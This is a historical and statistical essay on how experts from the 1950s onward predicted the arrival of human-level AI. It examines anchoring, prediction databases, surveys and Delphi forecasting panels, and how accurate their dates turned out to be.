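Anthropologists also used brain size to distinguish humans from apes. In *A New Theory of Human Evolution* (1948), the anatomist Arthur Keith set the boundary at a brain volume of 750 cubic centimeters, about midway between the largest gorilla brain and the smallest normal human brain then on record. Good had a similar idea about machines, writing in the 1959 report that probably no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near "the critical size", and that a great many exceedingly good ones would follow soon after.

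The resemblance is only a parallel. The references in the 1959 report and the notes to the 1962 essay don't include Keith or any other anthropologist. The nearest connection to a student of evolution is John Maynard Smith, the biology editor of *The Scientist Speculates*, the anthology that contained the 1962 essay, but his role there doesn't show that he influenced the lizard argument. Good's phrase "critical size" may well have come from nuclear physics, since he knew the paper in which Turing compared minds to atomic piles, where a reaction dies away below a certain size and grows above it. Good's use of neuroanatomy is documented, as he relied on D. A. Sholl's book on the organization of the cerebral cortex for his 1959 figures.

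Researchers have since revised most of these numbers. In 1964 Louis Leakey, Phillip Tobias and John Napier named a new human species, *Homo habilis*, whose brain they estimated at about 680 cubic centimeters. To include it in the genus *Homo*, they had to lower the minimum brain size to 600. *Homo floresiensis*, described in 2004, had a brain of about 400 cubic centimeters, close to a chimpanzee's, and apparently made stone tools. Good's figure of a million years was already becoming outdated when he wrote, because in 1961 a new dating method had given an age of about 1.75 million years for early fossils at Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania. The oldest fossils now assigned to *Homo* are about 2.8 million years old. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons by modern counts.

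More accurate numbers would hardly have changed Good's forecast. Even if the human part of evolution began when our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, perhaps 7 million years ago, it took up less than 1 percent of 3 billion years. Using 16 billion neurons instead of 10 billion would raise the cost by 60 percent, and Good had allowed for a factor of ten. The small-brained toolmakers matter more because they are evidence against using brain size to measure ability at all. But Good didn't derive the year 1978 from anthropology, so no anthropological discovery could have corrected it.

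### Good's successive dates

Good is the only early forecaster known to have predicted a date for roughly the same event several times. The 1970 date in the table is from Muehlhauser.

| Published | Good's statement | Date implied | Forecast distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ | about 1979 (1972 to 1989) | 20 years |
| 1962 | 1978 | 1978 | 16 years |
| 1965 | More probable than not within the twentieth century | by 2000 | up to 35 years |
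| 1970 | About 1994, plus or minus 10 years | 1994 (1984 to 2004) | 24 years |

In 1959, Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take twenty years to build "if it is done during the next 100 years", a condition that is easily dropped when the guess is quoted. He thought it more likely than not that the condition would be met. If he meant a 60 percent chance, and twenty years was his middle estimate, he was giving only about a 30 percent chance that such a brain would exist by 1979.

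He weighed the large number of neurons against the speed and falling cost of electronic parts, and the long history of evolution against its wastefulness. These considerations could justify raising or lowering a guess, but not choosing the initial one, so they don't lead to twenty years any more than Turing's reasons lead to fifty.

The 1959 report was based on a lecture that Good gave in December 1958. Twenty years from that lecture is 1978, the same date as in the 1962 essay. Good may have anchored on his earlier date, or he may have seen no reason to change his mind in three or four years, and we can't tell which from the report and the essay.

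The 1965 statement is compatible with the 1978 forecast, since someone who expects a machine in 1978 also thinks it more probable than not by 2000. But elsewhere in the paper, Good expected that what people and machines achieved by working closely together "by say 1980" would encourage large grants for further development, which only makes sense if the ultraintelligent machine had not yet arrived. He finished the first draft in April 1963, soon after the 1962 essay came out, so he seems to have abandoned 1978 within a year or two of publishing it.

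By 1970 Good had moved his forecast much later. The abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) mentions an ultraintelligent machine "within a few decades". His new central date of 1994 was outside the range he had given in 1959, and the new range excluded his earlier central date of 1978, so he was evidently not holding on to a published date.

A customary distance fits Good's forecasts somewhat better. If he had always answered "twenty years", his dates in 1959, 1962 and 1970 would have been 1979, 1982 and 1990. He actually gave 1979, 1978 and 1994, which differ by at most four years. But there are only three forecasts, the twenty-year rule was taken from one of them, and Good's own margins of error were wider than the differences. The revision test can't be used here because Good revised his central date only twice, by minus one year and plus sixteen, which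 is too few revisions to calculate a correlation.

Good also changed the event he was predicting, from "a really useful artificial brain" in 1959 to, in 1965, a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. The harder target may partly explain the later date, although Good thought the gap between the two was small. He considered it fairly probable that a machine with ordinary human abilities could become ultraintelligent at double the cost.

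He wrote that large computers would "surely" run at a billion pulses per second by 1980, but commercial processors reached that speed around 2000. His hardware forecast was too optimistic, whereas anchoring on the computers of the day would have made it too cautious.

Optimism is at least as good an explanation for his early dates. The 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, and someone who believes that has a strong reason to hope one will be built soon.

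### Chess as the core of intellect

In a 1983 passage that Muehlhauser quotes, the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the historian Pamela McCorduck recalled that the young AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s had great faith in chess. These scientists expected a few underlying principles to govern all intelligent behavior, and they thought they could isolate those principles in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other problems. On this view, the central problem of AI would be solved at roughly the same time as the first great chess program appeared.

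People at the time made milder claims. Turing suggested two possible starting points, having a machine play chess or giving it good sense organs and teaching it English, and recommended trying both. Good justified chess programs by saying that they shed light on artificial intelligence "without being too difficult to write". But he thought a machine that beat a grandmaster with a memorized opening would have won a hollow victory, so he proposed shuffling the pieces on the back row, which gives 1,440 essentially distinct starting positions.

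In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first AI programs with Allen Newell, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover an important new mathematical theorem, and write music of aesthetic value. He also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. In the same talk he said that machines would eventually handle the whole range of problems that human minds do, but he placed that only "in a visible future", not within ten years.

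When Burck wrote about the forecast in October 1964, it had three years left, and Simon still stood by it. Chess programs then played little better than an advanced novice. Simon had kept his published date for seven years despite slow progress, which is what one would expect if he were anchored on it. But he had also made the prediction formally and in public, which gave him good reasons not to withdraw it early. IBM's Deep Blue, which could do almost nothing but play chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

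Arthur Samuel of IBM had already explained why that might happen. His checkers program consistently beat him, but he told Burck that it won by detailed and unimaginative analysis, using its memory, accuracy and speed, and that a champion chess program would win the same way. If Samuel was right, chess was a poor reference point, and even a perfect forecast of when computers would master it would have been little help in predicting human-level AI.

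### Simon and Minsky in context

In his best-known forecast, Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like human-level AI, because in the same passage he expected people to keep many jobs, including work in rough physical environments, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services.

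Simon predicted that machines would be able to do all work within twenty years, but that people would still do some of it. These predictions are consistent because he explicitly separated what was technologically possible from what would make economic sense. He was applying the economic doctrine of comparative advantage, under which people can keep working even if machines are better at everything. If a machine drafts letters a hundred times as fast as a person but repairs engines only twice as fast, it is more efficient to leave the engines to people. His prediction can fairly be counted as a forecast of very general machines by 1980, although he didn't say how he arrived at twenty years.

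Marvin Minsky of MIT was usually vaguer about dates. In 1961, when he was 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime"; he died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Burck reports that between these statements Minsky gave a definite number, predicting that in thirty years computers would in many ways be smarter than people. Minsky also said that a machine that could hold a reasonable conversation might take ten years, or five with hard work, and that "if we loaf, we may never have it".

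Thirty years from 1964 is 1994, and a generation from 1967 is some time in the 1990s. Minsky's predicted date seems to have stayed about the same, as it would if he were anchored on it. But the two forecasts are only three years apart, and "a generation" could mean anything from twenty to thirty-five years. The 1964 forecast, that machines would be smarter in many ways, also set a lower standard than the 1967 forecast, that they would have few abilities left to match.

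These forecasters knew one another's views. Minsky said in 1961 that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared his optimism, and he was an editorial consultant to Good's anthology. In 1970 Good gave 1994 as his date, the same year implied by Minsky's thirty-year forecast. Their writings don't show whether Good took the number from Minsky or they agreed by chance. Either way, it would be a mistake to count the founders' forecasts as independent opinions.

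### The disputed *Life* quotation

The most extreme forecast from the period is probably not genuine. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist "in from three to eight years" and would reach genius level within months.

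Minsky denied saying it. According to the histories Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bertram Raphael, who worked on the robot, Shakey, and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context, and that Darrach described demonstrations that never took place. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald", misspelled Shakey's name, and wrote that the robot could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth. According to the historian Daniel Crevier, Shakey could barely navigate a straight corridor.

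The quotation is also inconsistent with Minsky's other statements. It would mean that he shortened his forecast from "within a generation" in 1967 to as little as three years in 1970, though the field had no breakthrough in that period to justify the change. Minsky later said that his view in 1970 had been closer to John McCarthy's joke that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. This is hard to check, because the earliest source Muehlhauser found for Minsky endorsing the joke dates from 1981. Still, the case against the quotation is strong enough to exclude it as a data point. Darrach also reported that other researchers thought Minsky too hopeful and estimated fifteen years, but that figure is no more reliable than the rest of the article.

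### More cautious voices

Some well-informed people were unconvinced at the time. In a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky suggested that the IBM 704, a computer from the mid-1950s, might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it only had more memory, although he doubted it. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait for Minsky's predictions to come true, and whether he would live that long. Claude Shannon, on the same panel, pointed out that a computer can imitate the brain only if someone can describe the brain exactly, which nobody could. In 1963 he wrote that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve nets "within the next decade or two" without a breakthrough in neurophysiology. Shannon was objecting to Good's assumption that enough components would produce intelligence without anyone knowing how to connect them.

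Burck found similar disagreement in 1964. Samuel thought that building a reasonable copy of the brain's wiring was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. The psychologist Ulric Neisser argued that human thought is closely tied to emotion and serves many motives at once, and doubted that anyone would soon program that into a computer. Such doubters seldom named a year, so most are missing from collections of predictions that give dates. Nobody surveyed computer scientists systematically until 1972.

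Twenty years came up repeatedly, even among cautious forecasters. Good used it in 1959 and Simon in 1960, and Samuel told Burck that in twenty years or so businesspeople might discuss problems with computers almost as they did with employees. These forecasts describe very different machines, as one would expect if twenty years was a customary answer rather than a separate estimate for each machine. But Turing said fifty years, Minsky thirty, and Simon ten for chess, so any such custom can't have been very strong.

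J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, started from an earlier estimate without being bound by it. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), which Muehlhauser quotes, he reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own before 1980. He divided the twenty years until then into five to develop close cooperation between people and computers and fifteen to benefit from it. He added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500", which puts the arrival of independent machine thinking anywhere from 1975 to 2465. He was the only one of these forecasters to name the estimate he had started from, and his range extends much further after 1980 than before it.

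## Comparing early and later published predictions of human-level AI

Most of the founders' dates had passed by the end of the 1990s, so later forecasters could not repeat them. They could still have inherited the founders' optimism, or the habit of saying "twenty years". Checking this requires predictions from many decades, and most work on the question uses a single collection of them.

### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

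Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analyzed a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled the database from the literature for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50 percent chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. Some forecasters predicted only something weaker or stronger than human-level AI. He left their dates unchanged because there were few of either kind and the two were about equally common.

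Some statements allow more than one reading. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not within the twentieth century. If this is a range from 1965 to 2000, its midpoint is 1982, 17 years ahead. If 2000 is instead the year by which the chance passes 50 percent, the forecast is 35 years ahead. The midpoint rule can therefore place a forecast about twenty years ahead even if the forecaster never had that number in mind.

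Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36 percent) were for 16 to 25 years ahead. If predictions were spread evenly over the next fifty years, 20 percent would fall in any ten-year range, so the predictions are somewhat bunched. But nearly two thirds fell outside this range, and predictions often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala called the bunching weak evidence that experts prefer to make predictions that far ahead.

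It is even weaker as evidence of a habit that lasted for decades, because most of the predictions came from the decade or two before the study. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* gives a correlation of 0.13 between the year of a prediction and its forecast distance. If all the forecasters had predicted the same date, the distance would have shrunk by a year every year and the correlation would have been −1. If they had habitually predicted AI about twenty years ahead, with some random variation, the correlation would have been near zero, but unrelated guesses would also produce that result.

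Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, the suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just before they die. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those (22 percent) put AI's arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the gaps between the two dates were spread evenly over 50 years, the share would be about the same.

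### The mistaken comparison of experts and non-experts

The paper's most quoted finding was that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34 percent) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39 percent). Armstrong and Sotala suggested that both groups might be using similar psychological procedures. Relying on a shared anchor would be one such procedure, so the finding seemed to support anchoring.

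The division into experts and non-experts came from a misread spreadsheet. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) points out that the data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster reached a date. The 62 "expert" predictions were those marked "expert authority", which seems to mean that they relied on an expert's intuition without further reasons. The other 33 included predictions by experts who had used models or arguments. Five people, including I. J. Good, appeared in both groups. The "experts" included Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the disputed *Life* article, and the "non-experts" included the AI researcher Marcus Hutter.

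Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but argued that the paper's broader conclusion, that experts predict AI badly, still stood. The post's reasons were that experts disagree widely, many of their past predictions have failed, and psychologists would expect expertise to develop poorly in such a task. The RAND Corporation's 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, still repeats the withdrawn finding.

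Armstrong then compared four groups, and Grace published the comparison with the correction. AGI researchers work specifically on artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

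These percentages would fit groups of only 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, so one prediction could change a figure by 5 to 13 percentage points. Still, twenty-year predictions are about half as common among mainstream AI researchers as among AGI researchers, although the habit should be strong in the mainstream if the founders had passed it down through their profession.

### Why failed predictions should look different

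Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012. Armstrong and Sotala found that the time between prediction and predicted date was similar for these fifteen and for the whole collection, and inferred that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors. Some of that similarity arises because the fifteen are part of the collection. More seriously, AI Impacts objects that predictions with short time horizons fail sooner than those with long ones.

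In its hypothetical example, equal numbers of forecasters always predict that human-level AI is ten, twenty and thirty years away. The table applies this pattern to three groups of three people, assuming that AI has not arrived by the end of 2010.

| Year of prediction | "Ten years" | "Twenty years" | "Thirty years" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1990, failed | 2000, failed | 2010, failed |
| 1990 | 2000, failed | 2010, failed | 2020, still open |
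| 2000 | 2010, failed | 2020, still open | 2030, still open |

Three of the failed predictions were for ten years ahead, two for twenty and one for thirty, although the forecasters as a whole chose each distance equally often. So if forecasters' habits never change, failed predictions should be shorter on average than the full set. The full set would have the same 3:2:1 pattern only if new forecasters in 2010 predicted much shorter times than their predecessors did. For example, if six of them said ten years, three said twenty and none said thirty, the totals would be nine, six and three.

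The similarity that Armstrong and Sotala found therefore suggests, if anything, that recent forecasters differed from earlier ones, but only weakly, because there are just fifteen failed predictions. The problem would disappear if the groups of forecasters were a century apart, because nearly all the old predictions would have failed. In the real collection, however, the predictions are typically about twenty years apart, and they typically place human-level AI about twenty years ahead.

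Comparing old and new predictions directly is better. AI Impacts did this with an edited version of the collection and found that predictions made before and after 2000 placed human-level AI a similar number of years ahead. The share of forecasters who expected it within any given number of years never differed between the two groups by more than about 15 percentage points, a gap that could easily arise by chance.

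All six predictions from before 1980 put human-level AI less than the collection's median of 30 years away. If each were equally likely to fall above or below the median, the probability of all six falling below it would be (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6 percent. This calculation assumes the forecasters were independent, but the founders knew one another's views, which weakens the evidence. The evidence still suggests that forecast distances grew after the 1960s, which a constant habit would not produce.

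### Who publishes a prediction

Published predictions probably give earlier dates than people in general expect. One reason, according to AI Impacts, is that publishers are more interested in early dates. Unusual views also attract attention, which should favor very late dates as well as very early ones.

Even a neutral search can miss the later dates. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the other five have no reason to. Someone collecting predictions will therefore record only the first five dates. Their median falls in the 2020s, about 25 years earlier than the median for all ten, which is about 2050. This is an extreme case, and AI Impacts puts the real bias at less than a decade.

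Collectors can also create a cluster by accident. An earlier version of the MIRI collection contained several predictions of exactly 70 years. They came from a group of people who had apparently been choosing between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never", and the collectors had entered only the first answer as a prediction. Someone looking for anchoring could have mistaken this cluster for strong evidence of it.

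Predicted dates are also earlier because optimists are more likely to enter the field. AI Impacts found that the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside AGI. These two groups made 29 of the 41 statements in the collection since 2000. But AGI researchers may know something that others don't, so the two-decade gap is closer to an upper limit on the bias than an estimate of it.

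Selective publication can make forecasters seem to place AI a customary number of years ahead, just as it can make them seem optimistic. Suppose that in every decade people expected AI in anywhere from 10 to 100 years, but only those who expected it within 30 years published. Every decade's published predictions would then lie 10 to 30 years ahead, even if no forecaster had seen another's date.

### The 1972 survey

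Surveys reduce this problem because people answer them whether or not they have something exciting to say. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published the earliest known survey on human-level AI. It covered 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in machine intelligence or close to it. According to Muehlhauser, 27 percent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50 years. (Rounding brings the total to 101.)

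In a 1972 survey, nearly three quarters of respondents chose an answer later than the twenty-year option. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median answer was fifty years, whereas most later surveys gave medians of thirty to forty. The 1972 median implies a date of 2022, and a median of thirty to forty years in a 2012 survey, for example, implies 2042 to 2052. The expected date therefore moved by only 20 to 30 years over those forty years, whereas it would have moved by forty if the median had stayed at fifty years.

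The survey apparently offered no choice between twenty and fifty years, so someone who expected AI in 35 years may have rounded up to fifty. This could make the median too late, but that person still wasn't following the habit of predicting AI in twenty years. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie wrote little about the method and may not have run the poll. Grace counts 63 respondents, while other accounts give 67.

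The survey is less helpful for judging whether researchers had changed their minds since 1960, because the founders had volunteered their predictions, while Michie's respondents were answering a question. The field may have become more cautious by 1972, or most of its members may have been cautious all along.

Under Armstrong's coding rules, any survey counted as one prediction at its median, so this survey of sixty-odd people had the same weight as one magazine interview, although the collection mistakenly listed it twice. Apart from this survey, Grace found only eleven predictions from before 1980.

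### Forecasters who knew one another

The edited collection contains 65 forecasts by individuals, which Muehlhauser grouped by source. Five came from the earliest AI scientists. Another 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who met on internet mailing lists in the 1990s, or corresponded with people who did. Interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012 provided 23 more. These three groups account for 46 of the 65 forecasts, or about 70 percent.

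Kruel's interviewees were varied, and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. But Kruel asked them all much the same questions within about two years, so their answers resemble a single survey, and we can learn little from them about change over time. Most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website MIRI created, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, had been active on the futurists' mailing lists. MIRI's contractors were therefore collecting many of their predictions from their own circle, and Muehlhauser suspects that people from another community would have found different ones.

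A standard formula gives a sense of how much this matters. If the errors of any two forecasters in a group of n have a correlation of r, the group's average is as reliable as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasts. For 18 futurists and an invented correlation of 0.5:

18 / (1 + 17 × 0.5) = 18 / 9.5 ≈ 1.9

On that assumption, the 18 forecasts would be worth about two independent ones. Nobody has measured the real correlation.

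The collection also contains little evidence that the founders passed a habit on to the futurists of the 1990s. For the years between 1971 and 1992, it has only three forecasts by individuals, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated computing power to the point where it would match an estimate of the brain's, so each had a stated basis other than custom.

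### Did early failures make later experts too cautious?

The founders' failures could also have had the opposite effect. Around 1973, the US Defense Department's research agency cut its AI funding, and a critical report by James Lighthill led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. Muehlhauser found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after that, partly because they had learned from the earlier optimism.

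Researchers still remembered the earlier exaggeration when the next boom came in the early 1980s. Companies were investing heavily in expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions on a narrow task. In 1982 Patrick Winston of MIT complained that the field was "being whipsawed by our history" and worried that a fad would again raise romantic expectations. At a panel discussion in 1984, senior researchers introduced the term "AI winter" to warn their colleagues about what might follow if they exaggerated again.

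The founders' forecasts gave early dates and short time horizons, so a researcher anchored on them would have remained too optimistic. Researchers who became too cautious moved away from those forecasts, perhaps too far, so it would be odd to say they were anchored on them. They could have been anchored on something else, such as the slow progress of the 1970s, but there is little direct evidence of that.

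The events of 1973 also came too late to be the cause. In the 1972 survey, taken before the Lighthill report appeared, 42 percent of respondents already expected human-level AI to take more than fifty years. Earlier disappointments may have influenced them, such as the US government's cancellation of funding for machine translation after a discouraging report in 1966. Not everyone agrees that the mid-1970s were a low point, either. In his history of the field, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson called the decade from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

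Researchers may also have stated more cautious views than they held. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) draws on the archives of a meeting that Michie organized at Lake Como, Italy, in June 1972 to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. Participants said it was too early to speculate about how their work would affect society. Powell considers this disingenuous and attributes it partly to threats to their funding. The participants were discussing social effects rather than dates, but researchers worried about funding would have had a similar reason to avoid naming a year.

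Showing that later experts were too cautious would require knowing when human-level AI arrives. According to the RAND review, the median date in a large survey of AI researchers moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023. This shift would make sense if the researchers had been too cautious before, but ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and even forecasters who weren't anchored to earlier predictions could reasonably have revised their dates because of it.

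### What a collection can establish about influence

Predicted dates can be evidence against a pattern. The 1972 survey, for example, is evidence against the claim that forecasters always put human-level AI twenty years away. But the dates alone can't show how forecasters arrived at them. Two people may give the same date because one read the other, because both used the same theory, or because both looked at the same evidence.

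Documents can at least show that a forecaster knew of an earlier prediction. Powell found that Michie had selected Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine for the 1972 meeting, and that the two had been close friends since their wartime codebreaking. So Michie knew of Good's forecast that such a machine would probably exist by 2000. But the survey Michie published eight months after the meeting had a median of 2022, and it doesn't indicate whether Good's date had influenced anyone.

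In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace later expectations to the idea of the Singularity, a point at which accelerating technology transforms human life beyond recognition. Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea from the 1980s onward. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom rejected their arguments and relied on surveys in which experts expected human-level AI by about the middle of this century. Fisher and Severini reply that Singularity thinking was so common among AI researchers that it probably shaped the survey answers too. About 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who conducted the surveys, and the more recent survey had a response rate of 31 percent.

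This is a good reason not to treat those surveys as independent of the futurists. It is weaker evidence of anchoring, because a shared belief in exponential progress could lead people to similar dates without anyone starting from a published number. A suitable anchor is also too easy to find afterwards. Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 and that the Singularity would come in the mid-2040s. A survey median near either date could look like his influence, even though the two dates refer to different events.

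The RAND review describes the tendency to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away as "moving horizon" bias, though it acknowledges that the evidence comes from a limited dataset. It also questions whether recent surveys have broken the pattern, since the 2023 survey's median of 2047 was 24 years away, still within that range. But the median in the 2022 survey was 38 years away, and respondents who habitually predicted about twenty years would have done so in both surveys.

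## Old technology forecasts scored against what happened

Forecasters in the 1960s gave dates for hundreds of developments besides thinking machines, including satellites, contraceptives and weather forecasts. Most of those dates have passed, so researchers can check how many of the predictions came true and, for the events that happened, how many years early or late the predicted dates were.

### How RAND's panels reached their dates

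One much-studied set of forecasts comes from Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). According to *Delphi* (2016), it was the first published survey to use the Delphi method, whose two essential features are anonymity and feedback. Gordon and Helmer ran the survey at the RAND Corporation. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants, and the outsiders included the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons, and each received four questionnaires about two months apart.

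In the first round, members of the science panel listed breakthroughs they considered urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer reduced the replies to 49 items. In the second round, each member divided 100 percent probability for each item among periods running from the late 1960s to after 2013. Gordon and Helmer then worked out the year by which each member thought the item had an even chance of happening. For reliable weather forecasts, the median of these years was 1975, and the middle half ran from 1972 to 1988.

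The third questionnaire listed the points on which panel members roughly agreed. For weather forecasts, the stated consensus was "not within 5 but within 35 years", and anyone who disagreed could explain why. Where there was less agreement, members gave new dates. The fourth questionnaire showed the majority's view alongside the dissenters' reasons, and members were asked for dates again.

### Feedback as an anchor

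The group's view is an anchor for anyone who reads it before answering again, and it is an informative one, the kind that moves people most in experiments. The questionnaire may have strengthened this effect. In the third round, people had to write a reason only if their date fell outside a central period, so it was easiest to choose a date inside it. Gordon and Helmer hoped to shield experts from the influence of persuasive speakers and prominent colleagues, but they acknowledged that feedback still exerted a "milder form of anonymous social pressure".

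The table shows the medians for three items, with the middle half of the answers in brackets.

| Item | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical control of some hereditary defects | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Widespread use of drugs that change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | different question | 1995 (1985–2025) | 1990 (1984–2000) |

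Across all the repeated questions, the width of the middle half typically shrank to about five eighths of what it had been. A simple model gives a sense of how large a pull this would require. Suppose everyone moves the same fraction *a* of the way from their own date toward the group's median. Every distance from the median is then multiplied by 1 − *a*, and so is the width of the middle half:

1 − *a* = 5/8, so *a* = 3/8

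On this model, people moved about three eighths of the way toward the group. Whether that was too much or too little depends on how independent their estimates were. If fifteen people are equally well informed and make independent errors, the average of their dates is a better estimate than any one of them, and each person should move almost all the way to it. Someone who moves only three eighths of the way is then sticking too closely to their own first answer. But if all fifteen took their dates from the same few articles, the group's median adds little new information, and three eighths may be too much. The same narrowing could therefore come from anchoring on the group or on one's own first answer.

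The model also can't explain the second row of the table. If everyone moves the same fraction of the way toward the median, the median doesn't change, but the median date for personality-changing drugs moved 67 years earlier in two rounds. Gordon and Helmer had reworded many questions between rounds to make them clearer, and could only conjecture that the rewording had narrowed the ranges.

The panels' membership also changed between rounds. The automation panel had 10 respondents in each of the first two rounds, 15 in the third and 19 in the fourth. Only 15 percent of its participants answered all four questionnaires, and 42 percent answered just one. Some of the convergence may therefore reflect changes in who replied rather than people changing their minds.

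*Delphi Critique*, a later assessment of the Delphi method, describes its typical result as manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus. Its conclusions about how people have used Delphi rest on illustrative examples, not a review of all the relevant studies, so they show that such manipulation is plausible but not how common it is. Gordon and Helmer themselves had called for research on how much of the convergence came from social pressure and how much from persuasive reasoning.

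### The machine that would score above 150

The automation panel's question about machine intelligence became much narrower over successive rounds. In the second round, panel members estimated when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and the upper quartile of their answers was "never". Gordon and Helmer then asked instead about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. In the final round, they specified that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams.

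In the third round, the median answer to the new question was 1995. The fourth questionnaire reported the majority opinion that such a machine was at least twenty years away but would come eventually, and a minority's argument that twenty years would be enough because problems such as pattern recognition would have been solved by then. After the panel read both views, its median fell to 1990. The upper quartile fell from 2025 to 2000, while the lower quartile hardly moved, from 1985 to 1984.

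This would be expected if the late forecasters had anchored on twenty years, but they may instead have found the argument about pattern recognition convincing. Or they may not have moved at all, since at least four of the 19 people in the final round had not answered the previous one. If four newcomers all gave early dates, the median would move from the eighth-earliest of the original fifteen answers to the sixth-earliest without anyone having changed their mind.

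In their sketch of the world in 2000, Gordon and Helmer shortened the item to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which Muehlhauser later criticized as too vague to judge. They had asked the panel a more precise question, under which a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would have counted. No such machine existed in 1990 or 2000, and programs that could read ordinary test questions and answer them that well did not appear until the 2020s. The panel was therefore about thirty years too early, although it was still more cautious than Herbert Simon, who had expected machines capable of any human work by 1980.

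The panels also gave dates by which they were 90 percent confident that an event would have happened. These were typically 1.8 times as far away as the dates for an even chance, so if the panels gave an event an even chance of happening within 20 years, they gave it a 90 percent chance of happening within 36. If an event has the same chance of happening every year, the ratio is log 10 / log 2 ≈ 3.3, which would put the 90 percent date 66 years away. Experts who expect steady progress toward a goal can reasonably give a smaller ratio. But Tversky and Kahneman suggested in 1974 that people find such limits by starting from their best guess and adjusting too little, which would also make the ratio smaller by putting the 90 percent date too early.

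### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had eight experts rate each one on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" for a remarkable prediction that had come true to "What?" for one that made no sense. According to Muehlhauser (2016), *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating fell in the top two categories. About 45 percent met that standard. Direct satellite broadcasts to homes and the pervasive business use of computers were among the best-rated forecasts, while human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst.

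In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright reported that about 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with 50 percent or less in each of the other eight fields. He suggested that steady trends such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, may have made computing more predictable.

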